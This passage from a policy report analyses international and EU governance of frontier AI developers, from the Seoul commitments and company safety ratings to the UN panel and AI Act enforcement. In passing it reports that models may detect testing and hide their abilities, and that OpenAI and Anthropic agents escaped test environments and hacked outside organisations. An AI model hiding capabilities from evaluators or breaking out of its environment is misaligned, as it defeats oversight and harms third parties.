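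The frameworks are vaguest where they should be binding. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Phrases like "may consider" are common in passages on pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't easily predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept a commitment, which is much the same complaint that developers make about vague laws.

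The newest broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The overall grade covers much that the Seoul commitments do not, including military use, user privacy and the treatment of whistleblowers. The grade for safety frameworks is the closest match to those commitments. It is based on four indicators of how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk.

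| Company | One of the 16 original Seoul signatories? | Full framework public by mid-2026? | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes (as Zhipu.ai) | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
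| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

Signing made no visible difference among the lower-graded companies. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul, and Alibaba, which did not, received the same grade for frameworks, as did Mistral and DeepSeek. Nine companies are too few to prove anything about the effect of a signature, but a customer or regulator would be unwise to infer much from one. Even a published framework can leave unclear how a release would be stopped. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, and they could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives.

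The grades are the opinions of graders who are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral replied that the method penalises developers that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That might excuse a low mark for built-in safeguards, but it is a weak defence on frameworks, since Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one.

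### Paris, New Delhi and the change of subject

The Seoul text sets no deadline after the Paris summit, and by then governments had largely turned away from safety. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, the Paris one the AI Action Summit, and the one in New Delhi in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. CSIS describes a shift in international meetings from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. Over the same period, Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

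At the New Delhi summit, AI companies voluntarily committed to share aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments study its effects on work, and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. These aims are sensible, particularly for countries whose languages the leading models handle badly, but they set no threshold for severe risk and do not make the Seoul promises any more specific. The frameworks promised at Seoul were due by the Paris summit, where the agenda shifted away from them.

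### The industry's own standards

By 2026 some developers were proposing to fill this gap themselves. The industry already has a body for this purpose, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2024 the Forum published an analysis of the common elements of safety frameworks. Unlike the outside assessments, the analysis gave no scores, and an association of developers seems unlikely to publicly give one of its members a failing grade.

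The proposals of September 2026 were more ambitious. Borak reports that leading companies wanted to coordinate on the pace of frontier development as well as on safety standards, while governments were examining recent hacking incidents involving AI. Shared standards would address a weakness of the Seoul system, under which each company sets its own threshold. If five developers agreed on what counts as dangerous hacking ability and how to test for it, outsiders could compare them and none would gain by testing less. Coordinating on pace is harder, because competitors who agree to slow down together may breach competition law and would need a way to check that the others had slowed down.

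### Voluntary rules for a young field, and the freedom to rewrite them

Supporters of voluntary codes usually argue that the science is too immature for fixed rules. A 2023 statute prescribing particular tests would probably have missed much of what matters about AI agents, while the OECD could rewrite its questionnaire to cover them within about fifteen months. Voluntary practice also gives legislators measures to copy. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and found the same four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The Seoul signatories had promised all four before California or New York made them compulsory.

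CSIS also places the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine and suggests that they reflect negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. One result of that lightness is a clause under which the companies' approaches "may evolve" as the science does, as long as they publicly explain the changes. The clause applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the fourth, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy an unsafe model. Read literally, it would let a company drop that promise, publish its reasons and still honour the commitments. The signatories also promised to manage risk effectively, so one could argue that only their route to that result is flexible, but nobody has the authority to say which reading is right.

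Under earlier versions of its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It retreated from that commitment in version 3.0, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged it to reverse the change. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made a pause depend on what competitors do. These four companies have the highest overall grades in the institute's index, and Anthropic still came first.

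A serious argument for such a change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, customers and researchers may move to a less careful one, and the danger arises anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI both favour keeping the option of a slowdown or pause, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would back a pause too. All three make this conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each can verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that no company has committed to moving first and that the proposals don't define what would trigger or end a pause.

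That argument may well justify a conditional promise, but then the company should have made one from the start. A pledge to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and competition already existed before 2026. Immature science is a good reason to revise a test that no longer measures anything, but a much weaker reason to revise what the company will do when a model fails the test. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to distinguish the two kinds of revision without a log of changes and reasons. The Seoul clause requires reasons but no advance notice, so a company can change its threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it.

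The freedom to rewrite its framework suits a developer's own planning, but it also makes competitors harder to predict. A company deciding whether to hold back a dangerous model needs to know whether its rivals would do the same. Several frameworks already measure risk relative to what other companies have released, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across companies. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can argue that its own model adds little extra danger, and a third can cite both models to make the same argument.

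## What can United Nations bodies and treaties require of developers?

No binding international rule currently applies directly to AI developers, although one could stop them from taking their safety standards from one another. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, but neither can require anything of a company. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty that binds states and leaves them to decide how to treat private firms. The UN bodies and the treaty can make regulation more predictable only if national legislators borrow their definitions, evidence or methods.

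### From an advisory body to a resolution

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, universities, civil society and business. They included James Manyika of Google, who co-chaired the body, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

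The idea of a UN scientific panel on AI came from that report, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The Advisory Body also proposed a regular policy dialogue and a "standards exchange" to keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems. It did not recommend an international agency with enforcement powers, though it thought governments might need one if the risks grew.

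Later that month the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue. The Compact is not a treaty. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can bind the organisation, for instance over its budget, but its resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations to states. The Assembly had no power over developers, so it could not give a new body that power.

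Governments took another eleven months to settle the details. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and with it the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly appoints them from a list that the Secretary-General draws up after an open call. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

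The Panel synthesises existing research in one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and in shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. It may consult outside experts informally, but it has no right to demand a developer's documents or test results or to access a model. The Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year at which governments, companies and others discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. Two co-chairs then write a summary. Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI.

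The Assembly used the word "requires" only for candidates for the Panel, who must disclose their conflicts of interest and commit to doing the work. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in September 2025 that regulation stays "in sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN provides platforms for cooperation (quoted in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*).

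### What the Panel found about governance

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, published its first report on 1 July 2026. The Panel wrote it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to regulate well but may get it too late to act (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

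Much of the difficulty is in measuring what models can do. Models may recognise when someone is testing them and hide their abilities. They also score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so those tests can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel also notes that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification, a weakness shared by the Seoul commitments.

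The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found them fragmented and concentrated at the corporate level. They rarely measure real-world effectiveness, and some have no measurement tools. The Panel also found that some countries have passed AI laws with "fundamentally contradictory rules". Developers could quote that line to support their demand for consistency, but the Panel gives no example. True contradictions, where obeying one law means breaking another, are much rarer than differences in thresholds or deadlines.

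The Panel concluded that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, instead of the model alone. A model that is harmless in a chat window might do serious damage as an agent connected to a bank's payment system. But a developer cannot know before release which tools every customer will attach. A law based on whole systems would probably measure risk better than a compute threshold does, but developers would know less in advance about what they have to test.

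The report has limits as a guide for legislators. Members affirmed only their broad agreement with it, and the Panel itself called the evidence on whether governance instruments work "thin" and plans a thematic brief on that question. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Yet the Panel described a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option", which is close to a recommendation and favours the Panel's own parent organisation.

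### The Geneva Dialogue and the 2027 deadlines

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Broad participation is the main thing the UN can offer here. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

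Not all of those countries share frontier developers' priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. A government without data centres or AI engineers has good reason to worry more about getting the technology than about thresholds for catastrophic risk. But a forum that puts capacity-building first is unlikely to produce detailed rules on frontier models soon.

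The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a digest by the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence", all of which a developer could accept without changing its practices. They are that AI holds promise that must be weighed against its risks; that divides in computing power, data and skills persist; that human rights, and children's in particular, need protection throughout a system's life; and that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

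The summary also records that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", a passage quoted in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) by the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. The Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that, as in any universal process, the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder.

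The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because Resolution 79/325 instructs them to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

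If governments agreed that testing AI agents before release is a priority, that agreement alone would not give a developer in Paris or Seoul any new duty. Someone would still have to decide what to test, how to test it, and what happens to a model that fails.

The future of the process itself is also uncertain, because the Assembly may decide at the same review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue and on what terms. The resolution schedules Dialogues only for 2026 and 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July expert meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI understood the mandate to cover only one more session.

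Heads of state and people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies also meet through the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched in July. The Commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. A few weeks before the launch, AI executives had joined G7 leaders for lunch in Évian.

### What the governments want

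The Security Council is the only UN organ that could go much further, because its decisions can bind every member state. In 2004 it required all states to adopt laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in theory require states to regulate frontier models in a similar way. On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

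However, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and one of them, the United States, is firmly opposed. At that meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the New Delhi summit in February, he said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI and objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

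The United States also objects to the Panel. The resolution that created it passed without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States voted against the list of members and called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. In July a White House adviser spoke in Geneva about AI adoption and economic growth.

"Centralised control" is plainly wrong as a description of the Panel, whose 40 part-time scientists have no control over anything and may not even recommend a policy. The worry is more reasonable as a prediction, because soft law does turn into hard law, as the OECD's definition of AI did in Europe. A government that dislikes where a process may lead therefore has some reason to object early. The United States does not object to international arrangements in general. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal with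 China on AI incidents, and the United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on supply chains for chips and AI that had 24 signatories by the summer.

China supports a central role for the UN and is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Participants in the July forum noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and thought the organisation offered more appearance than clear commitment. The forum's members are mostly Western experts, who might be expected to be sceptical. But even if the organisation grew, sharing technology and training would do little to regulate developers.

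The EU's representative in Geneva, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU also wants AI rules to rest on international human rights law. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, points out that the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Leaving a phrase out of a short speech does not amount to opposing it, and Japan's statement did not mention human rights either. But the post found little agreement on basic principles of regulation and concluded that access to AI was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

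Developing and richer countries had already disagreed over the Panel's design. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* is an insider's account by Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and have more say in nominations, but the richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones.

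### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can also join. Any state that ratifies it must make sure that activities involving AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention's principles include transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.

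Each state must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to those values. It must make remedies available to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and it must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It must also set up or designate a body to oversee compliance, and it must report regularly to a conference of the parties.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a state may either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare which it has chosen, and it can change the declaration later.

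A developer might sell the same chatbot in two countries that have ratified the convention. The first extends the convention's obligations to companies and passes a law requiring impact assessments. The second declares that its consumer and data protection laws are enough. Both countries may be complying with the convention, but the developer still has to read two sets of national rules. The convention also offers little guidance on models in development, because it generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

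The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification in May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification looks very unlikely while his successor rejects global governance of AI. The EU carries out the convention mainly through the AI Act, so ratification there changes little for a developer that already complies with the Act.

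If two states disagree about the treaty, they are to settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. A company that thinks a state has applied the treaty badly cannot use this procedure, though it could go to that state's own courts.

### Can advice make national rules more predictable?

Scientific advice has already influenced AI law. The best example is the International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit and that Bengio also chairs. The report has no legal force, but participants in the July forum said that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law, and that the incident-reporting provisions of California's SB 53 also draw on it (Tanner and colleagues). These were anonymous remarks at a private meeting. A shared list of categories is a modest achievement, but it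 lets a developer organise some of its evidence once for two very different legal systems.

The OECD defined AI systems before the UN did, and the Council of Europe adopted the OECD's definition. The UN Panel describes AI systems in nearly the same terms. Narrower terms still cause trouble, such as "serious incident", "loss of control" and "effective human oversight". The Panel found that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a requirement that a regulator can measure.

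Suppose three countries each require developers to show that people can stop an AI agent. One requires a log of every human intervention, another a shutdown test, and the third a named supervisor. If the Panel found good evidence that shutdown tests predict real failures and the other two measures do not, all three countries could adopt the same test, and the developer would run it once. A standards body would first have to write the procedure, and each country would have to change its law or guidance. The Panel can start this process but cannot complete it. It also depends on published research, and the companies hold much of the relevant data.

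The UN's AI Panel reports every year, and resolution 79/325 gives governments no power to approve the text. This saves years compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but probably gives up some influence. Governments help to set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. Its assessments take six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has grown more political, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to dispute the contents later, whereas the United States can ignore an AI Panel report it had no part in.

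A year between annual reports is a long time in this field. The Panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times as long in a year. The Panel's thematic briefs partly solve this problem. By September 2026, the Panel had already described how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face that July. But the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so a regulator should be more careful about basing a lasting rule on one.

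The political side is much slower. Governments promised a dialogue in September 2024, but it will take until 2027 to produce common understandings about which subjects matter most. In the meantime, SB 53 became law and took effect. Several participants in the July forum expected little from the UN without cooperation between the United States and China on specific issues. One suggested that the UN's most plausible role was coordinating existing arrangements. Resolution 79/325 left out the Advisory Body's standards exchange, which would have suited that role well by letting developers and regulators look up which definitions and tests were in use.

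## How does the European Union tie a voluntary code to a binding law?

Unlike the UN and the G7, the European Union has tied its code for frontier developers to a law backed by fines. The AI Act of 2024 sets short, broad duties for any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in much more detail how to carry out those duties. Companies may decline to follow the Code, but they must still meet the duties, which the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026.

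### What every developer must do

The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a developer to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model and to give it to the authorities on request. The developer must also tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training data, using a template from the AI Office. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

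A developer that releases its model under an open-source licence, with the weights public, is exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can amend the lists of required documentation as the technology changes, without a new act of the European Parliament.

The rules apply to some companies that never sell a model. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that building a model into the developer's own product counts as putting the model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover a model used only inside a company, if that use is essential to a product or service for others. A developer might keep its strongest model in-house and use it to write and check the code of its public chatbot. The law would apply to the in-house model only if that use is "essential", which is debatable.

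Customers who adapt a model usually stay outside these rules. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the developer of a modified model only if it uses more than about a third of the original training computation to make the changes. A hospital that fine-tunes a large model on its own records will use far less than that.

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, only 23 days after the Commission published the Code that explains them. Enforcement began a year later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

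### Which models pose systemic risk

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time or from others with an equivalent impact. Because the most advanced models change over time, Article 51 adds a fixed threshold. The Commission presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

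The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A company that has booked the computers for a run of 2 × 10^25 operations already knows it will cross the threshold, so it may have to notify before training starts. The developer can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, perhaps because the training went badly and the model performs like a much smaller one, but the Commission can reject the argument.

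The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appoints for two years at a time. An annex to the Act lists the criteria for designation, which include test results, model size and the number of users. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^24 operations that nearly matches the leading ones, and 12,000 European businesses register to use it. Under the annex, a model with 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high market impact, so the developer knows that the Commission could designate the model, but not whether or when it will. Six months after a designation, the developer may ask the Commission to reconsider.

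Article 55 then requires four further things of the developer:

- It must evaluate the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- It must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- It must give the model and the computers it runs on an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

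A developer can tell from this list that it must assess the risk of its model helping a hacker, but not how many tests are enough or how much risk may remain. The definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, includes harm to "society as a whole", so it does little to narrow what the developer must assess.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the Code with contributions from companies, academics and campaign groups. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a standard form for the documentation, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. Any developer of a general-purpose model can use those two. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

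Most of the ten commitments in the safety chapter form a sequence. The developer writes a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and reviews it at least once a year. For each model, it then looks for possible risks, and must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be.

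The developer compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance, leaving a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model. It must also protect the weights against theft, make particular people responsible for each risk and report serious incidents. By release, it normally sends the AI Office a model report with its results and its reasons for going ahead.

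Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, including the company's freedom to set its own tiers. But the AI Office receives the framework and the model report, including unpublished parts, and can ask for more. A developer that set an absurdly high tier for hacking would have to defend it to officials who can open an investigation. Mistral, which had published no framework by mid-2026, could still satisfy this part of the Code by sending one to the AI Office.

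None of these steps requires the AI Office to approve a release, so a developer can set its own launch date, which it could not have done under the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023. The uncertainty comes after launch, when the Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model.

The Code demands more than the wording of Article 55 mainly by requiring outside evaluation. Besides testing a model itself, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk. One of two exceptions applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. In practice, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to raise the risk. A cheaper, smaller version of last year's model could qualify, but a flagship that sets new records usually could not.

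The other situation is when a developer looks early for outside evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. It may then proceed without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception makes launches easier to plan, because a shortage of evaluators cannot delay them indefinitely. But it also removes the outside check where expertise is scarcest, which may well be where the risks are newest. And since the developer runs the search, it could benefit from making little effort, though the AI Office may ask to see what it did.

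### What a signature gains in law

A developer can show that it complies with the Act in three ways, which carry different legal weight. Under Article 53, developers "may rely on" a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, and Article 55 repeats this for systemic risk. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. A company that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess.

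In the earlier invented example, testers got past a developer's safeguards in 3 of 100 attempts. If a harmonised standard allowed five, the developer would have a legal presumption of compliance. If it relied on the Code as a signatory, it would point to its own tiers and its model report, and the AI Office could still object that the tiers were too lax. If it relied on other means of showing compliance, it would first have to persuade the AI Office that counting successful attacks is a sensible way to measure the risk.

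So signing the Code gives a developer less than a presumption of compliance. The Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". It also does not bind the Court of Justice, which has the last word on what the Act means. A signatory that follows every measure could in theory still lose a case, although bringing one would embarrass the Commission, which has endorsed the Code as an adequate way to comply.

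The benefits of signing the Code are mainly practical. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently, so they learn early how officials interpret it. If the Commission fines a signatory, Article 101 requires it to take the company's commitments under the Code into account.

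### Signing, signing in part and refusing

The leading developers faced the same law in the summer of 2025 and made different choices.

| Choice | Developers | How they show compliance on safety | How they show compliance on transparency and copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full signature | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Through the Code | Through the Code |
| One chapter | xAI | Through the Code | By other means |
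| Refusal | Meta | By other means | By other means |

The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, many of them small European firms, and includes no Chinese company. Some companies signed despite reservations. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Mistral signed in the same month that its chief executive asked the Commission to pause key parts of the Act.

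Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that it introduced legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. A Commission spokesman replied that every developer had to comply with the Act, and that those that did not sign would have to prove compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny. On its page about the Code, the Commission promises signatories "more legal certainty and trust" than they would get by proving compliance in other ways.

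Meta has a case that the Code goes beyond the Act, since Article 55 does not mention independent evaluators for the models it covers. But lawmakers left the detail to a code, and the Commission could argue that state-of-the-art evaluation of these models now includes independent evaluators. Either way, this complaint is about how much the Code demands, and is separate from Meta's complaint about how clear it is.

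The complaint about uncertainty is weaker. Meta has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the Code, but less guidance on how to meet them if it doesn't. The Commission's guidelines suggest that companies that don't sign compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that the AI Office expects companies to choose between signing the Code and "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is right, Meta has to work with the text it rejected, without most of the benefits of signing it.

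A company can still reasonably refuse to sign because the Act's wording is vague. If it expects to end up in court, it may prefer to argue about what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity rather than about a specific measure it promised to take. Signing would give the Commission written commitments to measure it against. By refusing, the company keeps its freedom to choose its methods, which is one of the things developers ask for, but it knows less about what the regulator will accept.

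xAI divided the question differently. It accepted the Code's detail on safety and rejected the rest, calling the copyright provisions an over-reach. That seems a reasonable way to use a voluntary instrument, but it says little about the company's practice, given xAI's poor grades from the Future of Life Institute.

So most of the leading Western developers chose the more predictable route when the EU offered one. This fits what they say they want, but it is modest evidence because signing carried little risk. For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Signing under those terms shows that a company wanted guidance and goodwill, but not that it would accept a burdensome rule for the sake of certainty.

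### The AI Office's powers

The Act gives the AI Office escalating powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, if that information is insufficient or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert. It can also require access to the model and its source code. Article 93 lets it demand changes and, in the worst case, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

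Before the later steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. This process is a second way for a voluntary promise to become legally binding in the EU, and it is more direct than the Code.

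Article 101 caps the fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent cap applies to companies with turnover above 500 million euros. A developer with 20 billion euros in turnover could owe up to 600 million, while one with 200 million could owe up to 15 million, which is 7.5 per cent of its turnover. For a large company, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far lower.

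The Commission may fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and must first let the company respond to its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Refusing to answer a request for information is a separate offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 101 applies the same 3 per cent ceiling to this offence as to the other breaches, although Christoph puts the maximum at 1 per cent of turnover or 7.5 million euros.

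In the spring of 2026, before these powers began in August, the Commission could only ask developers for access to their models. OpenAI had offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos Preview, its model with exceptional hacking abilities. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a Commission spokesman said the EU would make sure it got access if needed once the powers began. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

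It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that oversees frontier models at 36 people. CSIS's count suggests that about eighteen models were above the EU threshold in May, or roughly two officials per model. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was expanding.

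An office too small to examine every model has to choose which ones to examine, and developers can only guess which those will be. Its size therefore affects predictability as well as safety.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The powers took effect days after disclosures by two AI developers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped and had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then announced that its own models had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organisations. The Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, according to the Reuters report *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

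The AI Office began with routine measures. It opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models to report the models' developers, and it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

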